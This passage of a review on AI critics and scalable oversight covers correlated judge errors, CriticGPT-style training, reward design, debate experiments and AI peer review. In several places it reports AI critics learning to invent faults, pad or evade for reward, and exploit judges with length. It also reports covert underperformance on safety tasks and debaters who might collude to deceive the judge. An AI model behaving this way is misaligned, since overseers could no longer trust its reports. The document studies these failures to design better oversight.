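The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach, so κ = 0 means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies. The researchers had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

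Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. By the formula given earlier for correlated reviewers, the three models together were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

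The effect on a second check is easy to calculate. Suppose a critic is wrong about a share a of its claims, a checker is wrong about a share b, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share of claims on which both are wrong is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

Suppose a critic makes 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and the checker is also wrong on 10% of the claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the claims, so the checker misses 10 of the critic's 100 mistakes and catches 90. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09 ≈ 6% of the claims, so the checker misses 60 mistakes and catches only 40, even though its overall accuracy is still 90%.

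One remedy is a checker that makes different mistakes, even if it makes more of them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. The table adds a checker roughly like those small models to the example.

| Checker | Critic's 100 mistakes caught | Critic's 900 correct claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, correlation 0 | 90 | 90 |
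| Wrong 10% of the time, correlation 0.56 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong 35% of the time, correlation 0.07 | 55 | 305 |

The weak checker catches more mistakes than the strong, similar one, but it also rejects a third of the correct claims. It could be acceptable if a person reviews every rejection, but would be a poor choice if software deletes rejected comments automatically. The correlations come from choosing between answers, so the figures for checking critiques could be quite different.

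Using a checker from another company is not a reliable solution. In the same study, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave models the same fixed evidence for each claim. Even with this evidence, a Qwen model and a Gemma model, which come from different companies, were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

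*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a case in which four models from different families calculated how many times an accelerating object had turned. They all set the problem up the same way and answered 2,500, but the correct answer was 3,536. They agreed because they had all made the same assumption, which a vote among them could not have revealed.

There is also evidence that leading models can have quite different weaknesses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether AI agents' work met given requirements. The models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as required.

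These figures suggest that how much the models' errors overlap depends heavily on the task, but they don't necessarily mean that the errors were independent. If overlap means the share of all errors that two models have in common, two independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, and two that are each wrong 30% of the time by about 18%.

An overseer can measure how often a particular checker accepts a particular critic's false comments. To do this, the overseer collects comments by the critic that a person has found to be false, mixes them with comments the person has confirmed, and gives them all to the checker along with the artifacts. The share of false comments the checker accepts is the figure that matters, and the overseer can't infer it from the checker's accuracy on a general benchmark. A test with 100 false comments easily distinguishes a checker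 that accepts 60 of them from one that accepts 10.

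## Training critics to report only what is there

Besides checking a critic's claims afterwards, developers can train it to make fewer false ones. Most use reinforcement learning. The critic produces many outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so what the critic learns depends on which outputs the reward function scores highly.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

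The founding study is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings by paid contractors, who were missing faults in the code it wrote. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to help them. The closest earlier work was a 2022 project by Saunders and colleagues, who also trained models to write critiques, but used smaller models and did not train them on human ratings.

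CriticGPT receives a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes a passage of the answer and comments on it. Most of its training data came from contractors who planted bugs in ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. One contractor altered a function that creates several separate lists so that it returned the same list several times, which meant that editing one would change them all. The contractors were asked to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler.

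The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code. For each critique, the contractor recorded whether it found the planted bug, missed another severe problem, invented a problem or contained a trivial complaint, and rated its overall quality. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well with the reward model.

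Planting a bug gives the contractor one fault that is certainly real, so they can easily check whether a critique found it. On unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse in automated tests. But a planted bug doesn't help the contractor judge whether the critique's other complaints are real.

OpenAI could also adjust how much the finished critic reported, with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes the critic start another quotation where it might have stopped, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats. From the resulting 28 critiques it picks the one with the highest

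score = reward model's score + w × number of highlights,

where a highlight is a quoted passage with its comment and w is a chosen weight. Suppose a critique with two highlights gets 1.0 from the reward model and one with four highlights gets 0.7. At w = 0.1 the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1, and at w = 0.2 the longer one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. The weights OpenAI tried gave averages of two to five highlights.

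### More faults found, more faults invented

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally and an earlier contractor had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The paper attributes the advantage over ChatGPT partly to fewer trivial complaints and invented problems.

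Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more problems. Without the search, CriticGPT was so cautious that it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. With the search, it still invented problems less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than people did. The paper plots these rates without giving percentages and describes CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high".

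In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. These teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. Compared with unaided people, they invented more problems but wrote more comprehensive critiques. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques about as often, so people seem to have helped mainly by removing invented problems.

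CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer again with the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. In another experiment, on hard competition problems, critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors choose between a correct and an incorrect program.

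### Why a reward for faults pays for inventions

Suppose a critic has ten suspicions about a program. Two are 90% likely to be right, three are 60% likely, and five are 10% likely. The reward gives one point for each real fault reported and deducts L points for each false one. Reporting a suspicion that has probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). The table shows what the critic gains by reporting.

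| Deduction L | Suspicions worth reporting | Real faults reported, on average | False ones reported, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 1 | Five | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Two | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 19 | None | 0 | 0 |

If a critic loses no points for reporting invented problems, it does best by reporting everything, because a plausible invention might earn a point. But if the deduction is very large, the critic learns to report nothing.

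The deduction also works only if the rater notices that a report is false. If raters recognise half of the false reports and take the rest for real faults, then at L = 1 a false report scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 on average, and the critic again gains by reporting all ten suspicions.

A program can replace the rater if the critic has to supply a test. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave small models Python functions to judge. The answer "correct" earned a reward b on any program. To answer "buggy", a model had to supply an input meant to make the function fail, and it earned r if the input did expose a fault. In one example, a function that should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression uses n − 2 instead of n − 1, so for the fifth term of 1, 3, 5, … it returns 7 instead of 9.

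Suppose a model reports a bug in a buggy program and gives an input that should make the program fail. If the input does so with probability p, and the reward is r when it does, the average reward for reporting the bug is pr, while the reward for calling the program correct is b. When pr was slightly less than b, both code models learned to call almost every buggy program correct.

Too large a reward for finding bugs caused the opposite failure. When pr was three times b, the two models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. This happened even though they could never be rewarded for calling a correct program buggy, since no input makes it fail. According to the researchers, training a model to report bugs in buggy programs also makes it more likely to report them in correct ones. When pr was twice b, the share of correct programs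 called correct ended about where it began or slightly higher.

In another run, one of the models was trained only on buggy programs, and within 30 steps it called every correct program buggy. These results come from a single run per model. Still, a critic trained only on faulty artifacts is never penalised for finding fault with a sound one, so its training data should include sound artifacts too.

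### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). By October 2025 it was reviewing every code change inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Unlike CriticGPT, it can open the rest of the codebase and run code. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the same access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

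They put precision ahead of recall because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. The value of a comment, in their account, is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes later if missed, checking a critic's comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. A comment on a typo that would waste only five minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct.

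Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for the automated checks used in training code-writing models, accepting false alarms to catch more mistakes. They warn that a single verifier used for both purposes may fail at both. An overseer choosing a critic should therefore ask which purpose its developers built it for.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures suggest that developers find the reviewer useful, but approval is a poor guide to groundedness, as with the thumbs-up at Atlassian. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says comments can be hard to judge even with the code at hand. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment was wrong and found, after about an hour of study, that it was right.

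Favouring precision also makes a clean review less informative, because the reviewer may have suspected a fault and left it out. Trębacz reports that some developers had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as verification. The reviewer and OpenAI's code-writing agent use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. On the agent's code, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on the agent's code, but these rates don't account for faults that the reviewer never mentioned.

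### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts can invent its reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to find errors in mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Their first reward depended only on how closely the model's score matched an expert's, so the model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing errors that weren't there.

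They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and used the reward

R = format × accuracy of the score × quality of the analysis.

Because the reward's terms are multiplied together, a correct score with a worthless analysis earns nothing. Average analysis quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the model that measured this improvement also supplied part of the reward, so the critic may have partly learned what that model accepts.

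*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward directly. A critic rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and one also rewarded for its explanations rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is modest evidence that rewarding explanations helps.

The same study shows again why training data should include sound artifacts. Adding more expert-labelled proofs to the training data, most of them flawed, raised the critic's rejection of invalid proofs to 79.8% but cut its acceptance of valid ones to 56.8%. The researchers then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired, after which the critic accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and still rejected 77.0% of invalid ones.

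For reviews of papers, some developers reward citations that a program can check. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trains a reviewer that logs its findings and cites log entries for each strength and weakness. The reward penalises it for citing an entry that doesn't exist and for finishing before it has read every main section. In a human audit, the cited entries supported 98.3% of the reviewer's points, and 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper under review. If errors are independent, a criticism that cites three entries, like the one in the researchers' example, has about a 66% chance that all three are faithful (0.872³).

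ProReviewer mentioned only 27% of the logical errors planted in a set of papers, although the best competing system mentioned 21%. Training a critic to cite its evidence evidently doesn't make it notice most faults.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer and a program that checks the reviewer's references to other papers against its search log. This catches invented references, but a paper can appear in the log without supporting the criticism that cites it. The researchers also removed appendices and reference lists from the papers used in training, so a critic trained this way could learn to say something is missing when it is in the appendix.

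Training can also make a model's judgments depend on the artifact. In *CIVER*, Song, Haque and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for an existing code reviewer's comments. For each comment, they made one edit that repairs the alleged fault and another that changes unrelated code. The filter's confidence in the comment should fall after the repair and stay the same after the unrelated edit. The filter told faulty programs from their repaired versions 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but this is too unreliable for deleting comments automatically.

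### Training models to decline

A critic that never received the artifact should decline to review it. In October 2026, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* described TIDE, a method for training this behavior. The first stage trains the model to match questions with the right images. The second stage pairs each question separately with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when the image is right and decline in the other three cases.

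Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The AI judge tended to overcount mirages relative to human labels, so the true rates are probably lower. The table gives averages for four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
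| Wrong, different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, which automatic detectors also struggle to catch.

The drawback is needless refusals, which ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs. One run on another model, InternVL3-8B, had the fewest mirages (2.9%) but refused 44.3% of questions that came with the right image. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and needless refusals after training. In one case, making the model less likely to begin a refusal cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

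Ordinary training, in which every question came with the right image, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image still left the rate at 77.3%. The training data seems to need examples in which the image itself is missing or wrong. The equivalent for critics of code or papers would be training examples with an empty file, the wrong program or half a paper, but the study tested only images.

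### Critiques that are grounded but say little

If a critic is rewarded only for grounded claims, it can easily earn the reward without helping the overseer find faults. For example, it can state that the function is called `average_score` and support the claim with an exact quotation.

Models do learn such strategies. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained to avoid errors often gave overly brief or uninformative answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded for accuracy instead padded its answers with true but less relevant facts. Its accuracy rose by 24.7 percentage points, but its answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. With an added reward for relevance, the model won 54.4% of comparisons and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain.

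Rewarding coverage alone also fails. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rewarded only for covering a list of expected points wrote long answers with unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, these answers beat the original model's 10.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% when the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. These three studies concern answers to questions, but a critique can be padded or evasive in the same way.

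Another approach rewards a critique for its effect. *ProCrit* (2026) rewards feedback only if it leads a second model to a verifiable correction, so a generic comment that changes nothing gets no reward. But *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewarding a critic only through the revised answers neglects its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the reward also needs to score the critic's own judgement.

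Suppose a critic reviews the averaging function from the first section. It earns one point for finding the known fault, loses one for each unsupported comment, and loses 0.1 for every comment to discourage padding. It also reviews a corrected copy, in which dividing by blank rows is no longer a fault.

| Critique | Supported comments | Reward, original | Reward, corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
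| Only states the function's name | 100% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Only "Division counts blank rows" | 100% | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| All four comments | 50% | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| No comments | None made | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on the share of supported comments gives the first two critiques of the original the same score, while the combined reward scores them differently. Over both versions, a critic earns the highest combined reward by reporting the fault in the original and nothing in the corrected copy. A critic that makes the same comment about every averaging function it is given earns an average of −0.1.

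The list of known faults used to score a critic may be incomplete. According to *CodeReviewBench* (2026), repeated searches of the same 50 code changes kept finding real problems that earlier searches had missed. A reward that treats every unlisted comment as false would therefore teach a critic to withhold real problems it finds. Planting faults doesn't fully solve this, since CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors planted. It's safer to deduct points only after a test or a separate check has shown that a comment is false, and to give some credit for unlisted comments that pass the check.

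## Overseeing work that people cannot read in full

Grounding checks reduce how much an overseer has to take on trust. If the critic ties its claims to quoted passages, and software confirms that those passages appear in the artifact, the overseer can read them and judge whether they support the claims. An overseer who can't read all 3,000 messages in an AI agent's record may still have time to read the six that a critique quotes. The overseer still has to trust that the other 2,994 contain nothing that would change the conclusion.

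In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. Later experiments made the task harder by having the AI, or a person in its place, argue for a wrong answer.

### Judging a story from verified quotations

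In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people in all the roles. Each question had one right and one wrong answer and was about a science-fiction story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Two debaters could read the story and argued for opposite answers. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge saw only their arguments and their quotations from the story, which software verified as word for word. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so together they could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in a round.

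The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They let the consultant write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, to keep the amount of evidence equal. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, they found no difference between the two formats.

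The scoring imitated an overseer with limited time. A judge who ended with probability p on the right answer after asking for t extra rounds scored

log₂ p − 0.05t.

Moving from 80% to 90% on the right answer gains 0.17 points, enough to pay for three more rounds.

By the following year, AI debaters were good enough for debate to help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo argue about similar stories. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

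| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expect that, on the questions they selected, people with the story would score higher. Even so, people who saw at most 900 words of debate did nearly as well as people who had the whole story.

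*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the question was about an article the judge could not see, judges did better with debate than with no help, but no better than judges who had the article. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, debate helped little or not at all. Verified quotations therefore seem most useful to an overseer who could understand the artifact but has no time to read it, and less useful to one who lacks the skill to understand it.

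These experiments mostly measure whether the judge reached the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have paid far less attention to whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found the actual flaw.

### Accurate quotations that mislead the judge

Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the judges' errors in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when the consultant gave none, they couldn't tell whether it was hidden or didn't exist.

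Khan and colleagues found that selecting the consultant's most persuasive arguments lowered a model judge's accuracy, while selecting the most persuasive arguments on both sides of a debate raised it. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, and its right and wrong choices convinced judges equally.

An overseer with one critic is in much the same position as these judges, as is anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, the case *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares to theirs. Consultancy is a pessimistic model of ordinary use, since nobody instructs a normal critic to defend the wrong answer half the time. But a critic may lean towards one conclusion for other reasons, such as training that rewarded agreeable reviews. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a related weakness in debate. A protocol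 can produce the right verdict from accurate statements and still let the debaters choose what else the judge learns and how they frame it.

Suppose a critic recommends accepting a paper and accurately quotes passages about its large sample, careful measurements and main result. A second critic, asked for the best case against the paper, quotes a footnote in which the researchers say they excluded a third of the participants after seeing the data. Both critiques pass a quotation search and a claim-by-claim check, but only the second gives the editor a reason to doubt the result. A second critique takes about as much effort to produce as the first, so it is an easy defence against selective quotation. The editor still has to judge the passages, because a critic told to find objections will usually find some.

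This defence depends on the second critic finding the right passage. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the matter, but the debater never quoted it.

Later studies support debate but also show how it can fail. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Judges who started with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Consultancy also left people both wrong and more confident more often than debate did (20.0% against 9.9%).

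*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), that study found that debate was the most successful of four oversight games at a given gap in ability, but that success in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

A critic can also win by writing more. In early experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic soon learned to write very long arguments, which the AI judge preferred. The researchers now expect debate training to teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Khan and colleagues found the same preference for length and imposed strict word limits. An overseer who compares two critiques should probably set strict word limits too.

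A critic can also hold back effort, as OpenAI reported of one of its models in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). If a critic stops reading after the first three pages, everything it writes about those pages may still be grounded, so checking its claims against the artifact may not reveal that it skipped the rest. The best available test is to plant errors throughout the artifact and see which ones the critic finds, provided that it can't tell planted errors from natural ones.

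### Records of what AI agents did

An agent can produce hundreds of messages on one task, and an overseer may be responsible for thousands of tasks. Several tools use language models to read the transcripts. Transluce's Docent summarises and searches them. Anthropic's Petri has one model test another in simulated situations and a judge model score the resulting transcripts. Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute, scans large collections of transcripts for behaviour the user specifies. All three can link a finding to particular messages, so the overseer can open those messages without reading the whole transcript.

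Linking each flag to the message it cites also makes false alarms faster to dismiss. If a scanner wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and a person needs a minute to judge each cited message, dismissing them all takes less than two hours.

The overseer should also check who wrote the cited message. A scanner that cites the agent's own statement "All tests passed" would pass a quotation search, so it makes sense to require that any claim about what the agent did cite a tool's output.

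### Whether people look at the evidence

Links to evidence protect only the readers who open them, and people often don't. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked a link in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. An editor deciding on a paper has more reason to check than someone searching the web, but also many more claims to check.

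In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have been more suspicious to begin with. People may therefore trust a critic more if it adds a line number to every comment, even when the cited lines don't support the comments.

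Showing the passage beside the claim seems better than linking to it. Michael and colleagues did this in their experiment, with the quotations in a separate panel in the order they appeared in the story. The overseer could also be required to record whether the passage supports the claim before moving to the next claim.

Judges can miss evidence even when it is shown to them. In a quarter of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. In 14% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge went along with the consultant without plausible evidence. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a third of the judges' mistakes involved ending the session too early.

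Khan and colleagues report that AI judges, too, sometimes believed unverified quotations even though their instructions said not to. A warning label may therefore not be enough, so software should remove any quotation that fails the search before the critique reaches an AI judge.

### How often current AI reviews are wrong

King and Worthington provide the best evidence that ungrounded claims are now less of a problem in AI reviews than in human ones. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a special prompt and web search.

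GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in both orders. It chose the AI review with web search in all 132 pairs where the order did not affect its choice, and made no consistent choice in two others. Three former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons.

These preferences provide little evidence about grounding, because neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors had the manuscripts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 later repeated the comparison with access to the manuscripts and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

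In the more relevant test, a model checked individual claims against the manuscripts. The claims came from the human reviews and from the AI reviews written without tools, and the model didn't know who had written which. It marked a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For example, a reviewer might say that a paper has no robustness checks when Section 5 reports them. The counts of wrong claims come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), and the shares of reviews come from *Human reviewers wiped out by AI* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan.

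| | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checks | 1,039 | 956 |
| Found wrong | 57 (5.5%) | 152 (15.9%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 37.1% | 64.2% |

According to Xinzhiyuan, people reviewed 90 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the checker had wrongly faulted the AI. The researchers also inserted 258 statements that reversed a true claim by changing a few words. The checker caught them all and rejected none of an equal number of true claims. Natural mistakes are probably harder to catch than reversed statements, but the result suggests that the difference between AI and human reviews is real.

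The percentages depend on how the researchers treated claims that couldn't be verified from the manuscript. According to EconoTimes, they kept these claims in the total but didn't count them as errors. If half of a reviewer's claims were unverifiable, the error rate among the rest would be twice the reported one. Vague reviewers therefore score better on this measure too.

The overall level is also hard to compare with other studies. Lin and colleagues' experts found a false claim in only 1.7% of human NeurIPS reviews, compared with 64.2% of human reviews here. The two groups of reviewers may differ, but a gap this large probably also reflects how closely the checkers looked and what they counted. An error rate is therefore most useful for comparing critics within one study. Even then the results are mixed, since Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised more incorrect points than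 the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

Critics have questioned how far King and Worthington's results extend. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, summarises objections that the papers were almost all quantitative, that an AI model generated the dimensions for comparing reviews, and that the editors may not have known the papers' fields. Erz still accepts that AI models are excellent at reviewing papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the study concerns feedback for improving papers and doesn't test decisions about what to publish. These points do little to undermine the claim check, but more than one in three of the AI reviews contain at least one claim that the manuscript contradicts.

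The AAAI-26 trial gives a less favourable picture of accuracy. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed every paper in the conference's main track in under a day, for less than $1 each. Separate stages examined aspects of each paper, such as its evaluation and the correctness of its mathematics. Another stage checked the draft review for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and the system then revised the draft. The AI review carried no score and appeared beside at least two human reviews.

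The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On average, respondents rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. On a five-point scale, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors, but also 0.22 points higher for being likely to contain technical errors themselves. Factual errors and misreadings were among the five most common complaints in written comments, and the researchers mention errors in reading equations and tables. These figures measure the opinions of people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from AI.

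Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9%, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. For errors concerning a paper's significance, the stage devoted to them found 53.2%, but the final review mentioned only 44.8%. So a critic can find a fault and then leave it out when condensing its notes. The AAAI system saved the output of every stage, so an overseer could use software to compare those notes with the final review.

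Some of the difference between the two studies may come from the models. The AAAI reviews came from a system built on GPT-5 in 2025, while King and Worthington used a newer model. Products also differ in how much they report. The page for CMU Paper Reviewer, a tool from the project in which 45 scientists rated reviews, lists its precision as 95.5% with 4.7 points per paper. OpenAIReview has a precision of 57.6% with 18.6 points per paper. By these figures, the first produces about 4.5 good points per paper and the second about 10.7. An overseer who won't read the paper is probably better off with the first, while the paper's author might prefer the second.

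An AI critic's verdicts deserve more suspicion than its comments. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers submitted to a conference that accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. The four older models accepted nearly all of the 137 papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds.

### An order of checks for limited time

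Suppose an editor has AI critiques of 100 papers, with ten claims per critique, and one working day to decide how much to rely on them. The table lists the checks roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Check | Cost | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare lengths, hashes or file logs | Almost nothing | The critic never received all of the artifact |
| 2. Search for every quotation | Almost nothing | Invented passages |
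| 3. Run supplied tests and recalculate figures | Seconds to minutes of computing | False predictions and wrong arithmetic |
| 4. Give a checker each claim and the artifact | Around a cent per claim, more for long artifacts | Claims that the artifact contradicts, and real quotations that don't support the claim |
| 5. Ask a second critic for the opposite case, or check a list of expected items | One or more extra critiques | Selective quotation and omissions |
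| 6. Swap artifacts and plant errors | Dozens of runs | Generic comments, missed faults and withheld effort |
| 7. Have a person check a random sample | Minutes per claim | False claims that the earlier checks let through |

The first four checks can run on every critique. If the first fails, the editor should discard the critique and send the paper again, since nothing in the critique is worth checking. The fifth is most useful when the decision is close or a mistake would be serious. The sixth tests the critic, so the editor needs to run it only once for each combination of model, prompt and type of paper. The editor should run it before relying on the critic, even though it takes more work than the other five.

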